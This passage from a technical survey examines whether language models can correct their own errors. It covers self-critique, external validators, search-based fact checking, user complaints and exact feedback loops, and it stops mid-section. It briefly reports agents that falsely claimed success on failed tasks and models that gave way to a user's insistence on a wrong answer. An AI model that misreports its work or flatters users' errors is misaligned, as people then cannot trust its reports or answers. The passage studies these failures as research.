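*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes building agents around this division of labour. The model suggests a plan, and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether the actions are possible and the budget is sufficient. Soft critics assess qualities such as style, and may be language models. A controller combines the critics' objections into a new prompt, and the loop outputs a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

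Only the hard critics guarantee correctness, but whether the system finds a plan depends on the model's ability to suggest a good one. Kambhampati and colleagues report that 15 rounds with VAL brought GPT-4 to 82 percent in Blocksworld, but only to about 10 percent in the Mystery version, where plausible suggestions were rare. On a travel-planning benchmark where GPT-3.5 had scored at most 0.7 percent, critics improved performance about sixfold, but the score remained low.

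Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planner solves Blocksworld with far less computation. They argue for using language models on problems that nobody has fully written down in a planner's formal language, such as planning a holiday around vague preferences. Somebody still has to supply the critics. In the travel study, language models listed the kinds of critic needed, with light human supervision, and wrote working code for several of them. Such a critic runs as ordinary software outside the model, but it can contain the misunderstandings of the model that wrote it, as can the tests that coding agents write for themselves.

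VAL, too, only calculates where the blocks would end up if its rules were true. In a benchmark, those rules fully define the world, so the calculation cannot be wrong. If a real robot arm dropped a block, VAL, like the forecast heater, would have no sensor to detect the error. A verifier is therefore sound only relative to the rules it was given.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The hope that a model can criticise itself usually rests on an idea from computer science, that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Colouring a large network, like the SAT problems in the previous section, may take an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring is quick. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to chains of deduction, treating each intermediate conclusion as a point and each valid inference as an arrow. A model must find a path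 of arrows from the premises to the answer to solve a problem, but it can check a solution just by testing whether each step follows an arrow.

Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that this carries over to language models. If a model mostly retrieves text resembling its training data, the number of steps in a check is irrelevant, and that data may contain few examples of checking a graph colouring. GPT-4's critiques fit that view, but its Game of 24 results fit the view that checking is easier than solving. GPT-4 judged expressions almost perfectly once it wrote out the arithmetic, but it rarely found a solution at the first attempt.

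Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that the check itself was the problem. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, they prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to criticise its own Blocksworld plans by imitating VAL. For every action, the model had to look up the conditions that make the action legal, test whether they held, and write out the resulting state. The loop ended when Gemini accepted a plan, or after ten rounds. On problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8 to 85.5 percent, and to 89.3 percent when each verdict was decided by a majority vote of five. With a real validator in place of the self-critic, accuracy reached 91.5 percent.

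Most of the improvement came from the instructions in the critique prompt. On a harder set, with up to seven blocks, the loop raised accuracy from about 56 to 79.5 percent. The final score was 74.4 when the critique prompt left out the rules of the puzzle. It fell to 64.0 when the prompt also left out the three numbered steps, and to 57.5 when it no longer told Gemini to verify each action. Asking only for a general step-by-step evaluation therefore barely improved accuracy. Gemini had to keep a written record of where every block was, which let it make many small judgements instead of a single large one.

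Some of this gain may come from selection, since the loop allowed extra attempts and Gemini judged its own plans. But it can't have been selecting among independent attempts, because the sampling temperature was zero in most of the tests on the harder set, and the same prompt would have produced nearly the same plan each time. The plans changed because the context included the earlier plans and critiques. It is harder to tell whether the critiques guided Gemini toward correct plans or merely made it try something different.

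Most of Gemini's remaining mistakes were false positives, and it seldom rejected a correct plan. This is the reverse of GPT-4's behaviour on colourings and does much less damage, because the loop keeps the correct plans it already has. The method also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0 to 89.5 percent on the smaller problems. The smaller Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, did not improve in Blocksworld.

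### Self-checking in reasoning models

Newer models train on long chains of reasoning and often check their work before they answer. The claim that language models can't plan now looks outdated. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) gave models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the formal rules of a puzzle and asked only for a plan. It reported that frontier models rival the best planning programs.

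It is less clear whether these models succeed by catching their own errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models do after writing their first candidate answer. Most of the further reasoning confirmed that answer, and usually less than 2 percent of it turned a wrong answer into a right one. The analysis leaves out mistakes a model caught before its first answer, and a model that is usually right has few wrong answers to fix.

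Harder problems also seem to be harder to check. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), reasoning models were better at both accepting right answers and catching wrong ones on easier problems. A self-critic of this kind is least reliable on hard problems, where the first answer is most likely to be wrong.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that training for reasoning can strengthen this bias. As models improved, they became less useful for checking their own answers and more useful for checking answers from other model families. A model from another family is external to the solver but is not a sound verifier. It helps because it is less likely to make the same mistake as the solver.

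Training can narrow the gap. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to verify its own answers also made it better at solving problems, while training it to solve problems did little to improve its verification. Models trained to verify also used far fewer tokens per problem.

All of these checks concern answers whose correctness follows from the problem. Agents that place orders or change account settings must instead check whether the order or change went through. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claimed success on tasks they had failed, and found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, did so most often. False claims of success fell to 3 percent of failures in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could independently check the state of the service, although those tasks differed from the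 others in other ways too.

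## Factual claims checked against search results and user reports

A prompt or a set of rules cannot settle who holds a public office this year. A search engine can provide an outside signal, but a web page does not provide an error signal as a failed test does. The model has to judge whether the page conflicts with its claim.

### One outdated claim and three searches

Gou, Shao and colleagues built an early loop of this kind in *CRITIC* (2023) and printed some of its transcripts. In one, the model was asked who the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, an English county, was. It answered from memory that it was Darryl Keen, who had retired, and then checked the answer with three searches.

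| Query | What came back | The model's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The question, limited to the county's website | The opening of the fire service's Wikipedia article | No name, so nothing to compare |
| The claim that Keen is the chief fire officer | A page about Keen: retired, in office until July 2021 | Consistent with the claim, but there may be a successor |
| The service and the job title, with no name | Another part of the Wikipedia article: Alex Woodman, appointed September 2021 | Contradicts the claim |

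The model then changed its answer to Woodman and gave Keen as the officer until July 2021. The benchmark's answer key still listed Keen, so the corrected answer counted as wrong.

The model produced every verdict in the right-hand column. The search tool returned only measurements, and those depended partly on the query. The first and third searches led to the same article, but the tool returns at most 400 characters, chosen to match the search engine's snippet, so the wording of the query seems to have determined whether the model received Woodman's name.

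A comparison can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In a transcript that the paper presents as a success, the model replaced one screenwriter, David Diamond, with another, David Weissman. The passages it found linked both men to both films, so they gave no reason to prefer Weissman, whose name happened to be in the answer key.

### CRITIC with and without the search engine

CRITIC (ICLR 2024) needs no extra training. The model answers a question, then writes a critique of its answer and can send up to seven search queries while doing so. The harness inserts each result after its query. The model then writes a new answer from the question, the old answer and the critique. The loop runs for up to three rounds and ends early if the answer stops changing.

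Gou and colleagues measured what the search engine contributes by removing it and keeping the prompt the same, so that the model wrote the "evidence" itself. This self-written evidence resembles the imagined execution traces in the Self-Debugging experiments. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key, on 500 questions from each of three datasets. In the last column, the model revised only the answers that were wrong according to the key.

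| | First answer | Evidence written by the model | Search results | Search results and answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, ChatGPT | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA, ChatGPT | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA, ChatGPT | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| AmbigNQ, text-davinci-003 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 59.8 |
| TriviaQA, text-davinci-003 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA, text-davinci-003 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 | 43.1 |

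In the CRITIC experiments, ChatGPT gained 6.7 points on average with search results and 1.5 with evidence it wrote itself. The older text-davinci-003 gained 5.4 points with search results and lost 0.4 without them. Both models are long out of date, and on TriviaQA a majority vote over ten ChatGPT answers, without search, did as well as CRITIC. Still, the results fit the argument that a model's own text contains no new evidence about the world.

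With the answer key, ChatGPT's average gain rose to 12.5 points. Presumably, the search results helped the model fix many wrong answers, but without the key it lost nearly half of that benefit by changing correct answers.

Gou and colleagues also tested CRITIC on maths programs, with an interpreter as the tool, and on making text less toxic. The toxicity task used Perspective, a Google service that gives text a toxicity score, and the loop stopped once the score fell below 10 percent. The score and threshold together gave the loop a complete error signal. For 19.2 percent of prompts, at least one of 25 ChatGPT continuations was toxic. That share fell to 4.0 percent with Perspective's scores but rose to 22.3 percent when the model scored its own text. Because Perspective also graded the final results, the experiment shows that the loop reached its reference but doesn't show whether readers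 would find the text less offensive.

### When the error shapes the query

Search results can depend on what the model already believes, because the model writes the query, whereas a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on the heater's forecast. A model with a wrong belief may write a query that mostly finds support for it. In the Hertfordshire case, the query that repeated the claim found a page about Keen, while the query without a name found his successor.

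In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) measured this effect in small fictional worlds, where they knew which documents supported which answer. A typical question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one condition, the user adds a wrong guess and asks the agent to check it. The agent can then search for documents or open them, using at most eight calls in total.

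The user's wrong guess lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop occurred before either model read any opposing evidence. The share of trials in which the search returned at least one document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 points for Luna and 41 for Sol. In the 66 of 200 trials where Sol opened such a document, it never ended up with the user's wrong answer. In the other 134, it had no such document to compare with the guess.

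Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect, so searching does not inherently cause the problem. The search tool also exaggerates the problem because it ranks documents by matching words. Including the wrong name in a query therefore raises the ranking of documents that contain it. The models' own guesses had smaller and less consistent effects than the user's guesses.

Search systems that compare meanings may have a milder version of the problem. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, on queries that contained a user's misconception. A standard reranker had to return ten passages to include the one correcting the misconception as often as the paper's method did with five.

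Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found no such loss in a more realistic setting. Their agents searched about 100,000 documents with a tool that compares meanings, after a wrong answer had appeared in the conversation, usually one that the same model had given earlier. The share of answer-bearing pages that the searches found went from 50.4 to 51.4 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 24.6 to 31.4 percent for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia. Overall, the evidence that errors make queries worse is strong for some models when a user supplies a wrong guess and the search uses keywords, but weak for a model's own errors.

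Search results can also steer an agent after the first query. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same medical studies in two orders, with either the supporting or the opposing studies first. After four searches, the average direction of the evidence the agents had read differed by 0.24 between the two orders, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Ordinary benchmarks may hide these effects. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), models without tools correctly answered an average of 39 percent of the questions in existing search benchmarks in at least one of four attempts. A query based on a model's belief works well when the belief is right, as it is for many of these questions.

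One remedy is to tell the agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis. This instruction helped Luna and Sol find some of the missing documents and raised their accuracy. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) goes further and starts separate searches from several hypotheses, because extra searches in a wrong direction may only make an agent more confident.

### When the model decides which passage counts

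Even a good search result has no effect unless the model opens it, recognizes that it is relevant to the claim and gives it enough weight. In another CRITIC transcript, the model was asked which city the Tennessee Volunteers football team's conference is based in. It correctly answered Birmingham and found a page confirming that the conference has its headquarters there. It then decided that it had answered the wrong question and changed its answer to Knoxville, where the team plays.

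Pagadala and colleagues isolated this step by removing the search tool and putting passages that included the right answer directly into the context. With the passages unchanged, they compared a model's answers with and without one extra line in which the model confidently stated its own earlier wrong answer. The extra line lowered Nemotron's accuracy from 73.2 to 57.2 percent. Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss lost two points or less, so for most of these models, clear evidence outweighed their own earlier text.

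The earlier text had more effect when the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer. Given only such passages, Gemma declined to answer 383 questions. When the context also included its earlier wrong answer, it repeated that answer for 160 of them, even though the answer added no new evidence.

Agents also choose which search results to read. In a small experiment with about 25 questions per agent, Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of runs. Inserting the decisive passage into the context, rather than an irrelevant one, raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 51 points and Nemotron's by 22. Nemotron gained less partly because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it hit its limit and then gave no answer.

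A model can also open the right document and still answer wrongly. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, MiniMax M2.5 gave the user's wrong answer in 45 percent of trials where it had opened opposing evidence. Instructing it to look for such evidence made it open more, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

Facts that change over time, such as the name of a fire chief, may be especially hard to correct with search results. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), whether a fact changes over time was the most consistent sign that a passage would fail to override a model's answer, more so than how well known the fact is. These are also the facts for which a model most needs search.

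An agent can also notice a conflict but leave it out of its answer. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions about which the underlying model held a confident but wrong belief. On one benchmark, GPT-5 acknowledged uncertainty in only 1.6 percent of its wrong answers. A short added instruction to name unresolved conflicts raised this to 60.7 percent, but accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 percent.

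### What a complaint adds

A user who complains has already read the answer or tried it out, compared it with what they wanted, and found that it falls short. Even a complaint as vague as "that's wrong" is an error signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such reports help. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each of a set of answers to difficult questions about software, maths and logic. In one case, it removed the condition from a database command, which then deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote simulated complaints at three levels of detail. Then Gemini or the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised the answer, with or without a complaint. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each model fixed.

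| Model | No complaint | Told only that it is wrong | Told what is wrong | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

The most detailed complaints added 9 points for Gemini and 32 for Qwen (35 by another set of figures in the paper). Qwen, the smaller model, had more to gain because it missed more errors by itself. But a complaint that contains the fix mostly tests whether the model can follow an instruction. The bare verdict is a fairer measure of the error signal alone, and it added 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. Gemini's 86 percent without any complaint shows that most of these errors were visible in the text.

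The pattern was similar for 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The share of problems fixed rose from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because the model that judged the fixes agreed with human annotators only modestly more often than expected by chance.

A second model could not reliably replace the user's feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real cases in which only the revision made with the user's complaint had solved the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. It preferred the successful revision in 34 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54 percent of Qwen's.

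Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. This filter excluded about half of the real complaints, probably including those that matter most here, so their figures do not directly measure the value of learning an unstated preference.

Suppose two people send the same request for a pasta recipe, and only one of them is vegan. Until the vegan objects to a draft, the context is the same in both conversations, so the model cannot tell them apart, however often it rereads its draft. A search engine can't help either, because no web page records what this person eats. The missing fact belongs to the reference state, which the prompt did not fully specify. The complaint adds that fact to the context, much as a homeowner turns up the thermostat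 after finding 20 °C too cold. The model can then check its next draft for cheese by rereading it.

Users have this authority over what they want, but not over facts. Pagadala and colleagues also had a simulated user insist on the model's earlier wrong answer and ask the model to confirm it, even though the context included passages with the right answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points, mostly because it agreed with the user. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell by 12.6 points, more often because it declined to answer. When a user disputes a date or a name, the model has to treat the complaint as evidence and weigh it against the passages.

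## Exact error reports that models fail to act on

In many of the cases so far, the comparison itself went wrong. A test held the wrong expected value, a self-critic rejected a correct colouring, or a search returned nothing that contradicted the claim. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed that source of failure in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. In their experiments, a model writes a text, and a short program reports every requirement that the text still violates. The same rules produce the report and decide whether the text passes, so the report cannot be wrong or incomplete.

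A perfect outside comparator does not guarantee that a model will eventually succeed. Across 19 models given one, the average success rate ranged from 17.4 to 99.8 percent.

### Nineteen models and one checker

There are three kinds of task, with 480 cases of each. A length task requires an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and the inclusion of a few specified words or phrases. A word task requires certain words, sometimes at given positions or at the ends of sentences. A sentence task fixes the number of sentences and either forbids certain words or limits the length of each sentence. On a length task, the error report gives the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing required words. The model has up to eight revisions, and the loop stops at the first draft that meets every requirement.

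The table gives the percentage of successful cases for ten of the models.

| Model | Length, first draft | Length, final | Words, final | Sentences, final | Average, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
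| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.2 | 10.4 | 26.3 | 62.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Some of these successes were first drafts that passed without any feedback, including nearly all of Qwen3 1.7B's. Averaged over the three kinds of task, 16.3 percent of its first drafts passed, and eight rounds of exact error reports raised its pass rate by about one percentage point. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate rose from 57.9 to 99.8 percent.

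Differences in the starting drafts do not fully explain the gaps between models. Llama 3.1 8B and three other models revised identical drafts on 240 of the length tasks. Llama brought 85 percent of GLM-4's drafts to the target, while GLM-4 brought 8 percent. Llama led by 42 to 77 percentage points in all six such comparisons.

### Requested and actual changes

In the notation used for the thermostat, the target length is r, the draft's word count is y, and the error signal e = r − y is the number of words to add (or to delete, if e is negative). If the model changes the count by a, the next error is e − a. A model that made exactly the requested change would get the length right in one revision.

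To find out what models do instead, Jiang, Liu and colleagues held the drafts fixed and varied only the target, so the change requested in the report was 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. They plotted the median actual change against the requested change to get the model's response curve. Exact correction would produce a straight diagonal line.

Suppose a draft has 120 words and the target is 100. The table shows how the draft changes over five revisions by four hypothetical models, each with a different response curve.

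| Response to the report | Draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole change | 120 | 100 | | | | |
| Half the change, rounded up | 120 | 110 | 105 | 102 | 101 | 100 |
| Half the change, but none for requests under 10 words | 120 | 110 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Twice the change | 120 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 120 | 80 |

The report is exact in every cell. The second model under-corrects, which only slows it down. The third has a dead zone, a range of errors that produce no response, so it stays five words over the target however often the checker reports the error. A dead zone of half a degree is harmless in a living room, but on a length task 99 words is as much a failure as 50. The fourth model over-corrects like the unstable heater from the first section at K = 2, so each error is as large as the last and has the opposite sign.

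Real models showed all of these faults. For every request tested, from deleting 10 words to adding 20, the median response of Qwen3 30B-A3B was no change. Qwen3 32B could delete too many words when the draft was too long, but it added too few when the draft was too short. Llama 3.1 8B changed the word count in the right direction 90 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for Qwen3 8B, which left the count unchanged in half of its revisions.

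Post-training can change these curves, but not always for the better. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a dead zone for deletions, which instruction tuning largely removed. In Qwen3 8B, instruction tuning cut the share of revisions that made the error larger from 47 to 14 percent, but raised the share that left the length unchanged from 36 to 50 percent.

The curves kept their shape on new texts, but they predict a full run of eight revisions only modestly well. Using each model's own curve instead of one shared curve reduced the average error in predicting its edits from 17.5 to 15.5 words. For six of the nine models compared, predicting no change in word count was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

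### Drafts that come back

Most failed runs repeated the same draft, as might be expected of a model with a dead zone. An exact copy of an earlier draft appeared in 85 percent of the failed length runs, 79 percent of the failed word runs and 90 percent of the failed sentence runs. About half or more of the failures of each kind ended with three identical drafts in a row. Another 14 percent of the length failures ended in a cycle of two to four drafts, like the one in the last row of the table above.

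The smaller models always chose the most likely next token, which may encourage repetition but doesn't seem to explain their failures. When they sampled randomly instead on 60 length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B performed about the same, and Qwen3 14B did slightly worse.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, but the extra revisions helped only Llama 3.1 8B much. It produced ten of the twelve runs that then succeeded. Another 19 filled the context window.

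Among length runs still unfinished after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts had much lower odds of finishing later, even after adjustment for the size of the remaining error. Repetition may not cause these failures, since whatever makes a model repeat a draft could also stop it from finding the right change.

Earlier drafts in the context may be one reason models fail to act on exact error reports, because a model tends to err more when its context contains its own errors. To test this, the experimenters took runs in which the model had just repeated a draft and continued each run twice, once with the whole dialogue in context and once with only the task, the current draft and the current error report.

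| Model | New draft next, full dialogue versus deleted | Final success, full dialogue | Final success, dialogue deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 83 runs | 42 points more often when deleted | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4 9B, 120 runs | 49 points more often when deleted | 3.3 | 8.3 |

Deleting the dialogue made the drafts different, and it also made the next edit more likely to go in the right direction and to reduce the error. But final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, and the gain for Llama (from 9 to 18 successful runs) was not significant by one of the paper's two tests.

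In other models and tasks, the effect of deleting the dialogue ranged from a 36-point decrease in repetition to a 61-point increase. Some of the increases occurred because the first revision had repeated the first draft, so deleting the dialogue recreated the prompt that had produced the repeat. In 199 of 209 such cases, the model wrote the same text again.

### Seeing an error and closing it

A single success rate combines three failures that can occur separately. The model may not notice the error, its next change may not address it, or its changes may never remove every error.

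The weak models carry more information about the error than their revisions suggest. Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three pairs of models, taken at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to revise. From these activations alone, the classifiers correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short 81 to 94 percent of the time. For the tuned Qwen3 8B the figure was 88 percent, although the model itself moved in the right direction only about half as often. Because the error report states the direction outright, this shows only that the information reached the point where writing starts, not that the model used it.

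Gemma 2 9B's median edits were close to the requested ones in both directions, but it completed only 30 percent of the length tasks. Individual edits can fall on either side of an accurate median, and a single stray word or missing required phrase is enough to fail these tasks. The experiment with deleted dialogue also suggests that better edits don't necessarily complete more tasks, since improving individual edits led to few extra successes.

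### Feedback from someone who knows the answer

Useful feedback on a failed chain of reasoning has to describe what went wrong, which is harder than reporting a word count. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Claude models from 2024 and 2025 on nine sets of questions, ranging from trivia to competition maths. Software compared each answer with the answer key and returned the wrong ones with feedback, for up to ten attempts at correction.

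In the paper's example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 and then loses 2 more. The model correctly works out that 35 are left after the first loss, but then subtracts the 2 from 58. After receiving feedback to subtract the 2 from 35, it answers 33.

There were three types of feedback. The simplest was a notice that the answer was wrong, with no explanation. In the second, the model explained its own mistake after seeing the right answer and a worked solution, if there was one. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation from the same material. Software removed the final answer from the explanations before the model tried again.

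Llama 4 Maverick solved more problems with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations than with verdicts alone. Its score rose by 26.7 percentage points to 73.3 percent on problems from AIME, a maths competition, and by 10.6 points to 96.5 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

But scores levelled off below the "target accuracy", the score an ideal model would reach by making full use of the feedback. The target allows for cases in which the feedback itself was poor. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below it on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to seven problems.

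OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the questions that the two Claude versions still had not solved. Depending on the dataset, it labeled 63 to 100 percent of them as failures to use good feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96 percent of the time.

The paper calls these failures "resistance", which suggests that models stick to their answers, and some of their behaviour fits that description. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to an option after being told it was wrong, although ruling it out would have improved their odds.

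Other failures look more like an inability to use the feedback. One problem was to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4, assuming that the region is a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. The model received feedback that the boundaries are slanted lines, each halfway between the centre and a corner. When asked whether it had updated its understanding, it said it had and repeated the point about slanted lines. It then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

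The feedback was correct, but it left the calculation to the model. If the rectangle is divided into quarters, each quarter has the rectangle's centre at one corner and one of the rectangle's corners diagonally opposite. The slanted boundary passes through the middle of each quarter, and any line through the middle of a rectangle halves its area, so the answer is 1/2. A model can accept that the boundary is slanted and still not work out that it halves each quarter. Across all the tasks, models answered that they understood the feedback more than 95 percent of the time.

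Multiplication in base 16 is a more extreme example. The feedback included the intermediate products and left out only the final sum, yet no model scored above 20 percent after ten rounds.

One of the paper's examples of resistance may not be a failure. When asked which crop began the Green Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and kept that answer after receiving feedback based on an answer key that listed a different one. Norman Borlaug's high-yielding wheat in Mexico is usually considered the starting point, so the key is probably wrong, and following the feedback would have made the answer worse.

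### Explanations for the ceiling

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether topic familiarity, reasoning complexity, or some questions being hard for every model could explain the pattern, and found that none of them did. Familiarity, measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages, had no consistent relation to improvement. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, though this is only one model on one pair of tasks. Three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 141 five-digit multiplications that at least one of them got wrong, only one was missed by all three, although the overlap on AIME was 5 out of 14.

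Confidence did predict which answers would resist correction. The measure was semantic entropy. The experimenters sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped those that agreed, and computed

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the estimated probability of group i. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two equally likely answers, H is about 0.69. Feedback corrected almost none of the errors where H was near zero, and 40 to 80 percent of them where H was high.

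This result is partly circular, because the model had already seen the feedback when it produced the 50 answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading the feedback has already failed to act on it, and its low entropy adds little further information. Another measure of confidence, based on the token probabilities in the model's first answer, predicted improvement poorly.

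The experimenters forced variety by having the model generate 25 answers at a time and discarding those it had already tried. Scores rose somewhat but stayed below the target. Raising the sampling temperature without this filter helped very little.

### Small models that write their own hints

In both of these experiments, most of the feedback came from outside the model being corrected. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) instead had models describe their own errors. Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were each shown their own faulty reasoning and the correct answer. Each model wrote a short hint meant to help without revealing the answer, then tried the question again with the hint.

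Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average with the hint, compared with 2.45 points when the model was told only that its last answer was wrong. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or irrelevant text. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot explain its mistake when shown the answer is unlikely to do so without it. That seems reasonable for models of this size, and they do not extend the claim to larger ones.

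The experiment is a less direct test of whether models can act on feedback. According to the paper, the model receives the question and the hint in the last step, but not its earlier answer. A small gain could therefore come from a poor hint, a failure to use a good one, or a lack of information about which answer to avoid.

### The models that succeed

Larger models did not consistently do better on the length, word and sentence tasks. Llama 3.1 8B completed far more length tasks than Qwen3 32B. Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 8B version on length (88 percent against 79) but worse on words (43 percent against 51).

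Some of the difference also comes from how the experimenters ran the models. Llama 3.1 8B completed 79 percent of the length tasks when the dialogue used the model's own chat format and 48 percent with plain text. Jiang, Liu and colleagues turned off "thinking", the reasoning that some models write before an answer, wherever they could in the models they ran themselves. The Qwen3 models might have done better with it on.

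Even with detailed instructions, models differ in how well they correct errors. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B left more of the planted errors in place than Gemini 3 Flash, even when the complaints contained the fix.

The strongest models have almost no trouble with exact reports. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in only 3 of its 1,440 runs, and its success rate on length tasks is too high to come from the checker selecting a lucky draft. About 5 percent of its first drafts met the length requirements. At that rate, nine independent drafts would include a success in at most 38 percent of cases, but the loop reached 99.6 percent. For Qwen3 14B, the same calculation gives at most 19 percent, and the loop reached 16 percent. Both models received equally exact reports, but only GPT-5.6 Sol's score is clear evidence of negative feedback.

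## Long runs, planted errors and altered activations

The disturbance test also works on models that read only their own text. An experimenter changes that text, or changes the model's activations as it writes. Some models then return to the right answer or topic, while others carry the error forward unchanged or make more errors because of it.

### Wrong answers that lead to more wrong answers

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task so easy that most failures must come from its length. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the user supplies one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −5, the correct replies to "apple" and then "grape" are 12 and 7. The user never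 comments on the totals, so the model's own list of answers is the only record of how it is doing.

The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If a model has a constant chance p of being right on each turn, its chance of making no mistakes in t turns is p^t, so a 50 percent chance at 15 turns corresponds to p of about 0.955. Accuracy was higher than that on the first turns and lower on later ones. Early errors carried forward can't alone explain this decline, because the scoring counted a turn as right if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

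The models could have been getting worse because the context was longer or because it contained their mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones at a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, including for the large models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It likely happens because models learn to write plausible continuations, and another wrong total is a plausible continuation of a list full of wrong totals.

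A simple model shows what this can do over a long run. Let h be the share of wrong answers in the history, and suppose that the chance of an error on the next turn is

a + b·h

where a is the error rate after a clean history. The number b plays the part of Powers's loop gain, since it gives the fraction of a change in past errors that comes back as a change in new ones. Over a long run, the share of errors settles where h = a + b·h, which gives

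h = a/(1 − b)

The table uses an assumed error rate of 2 percent after a clean history. The last column shows the error rate on the next turn if an experimenter makes half of the history wrong.

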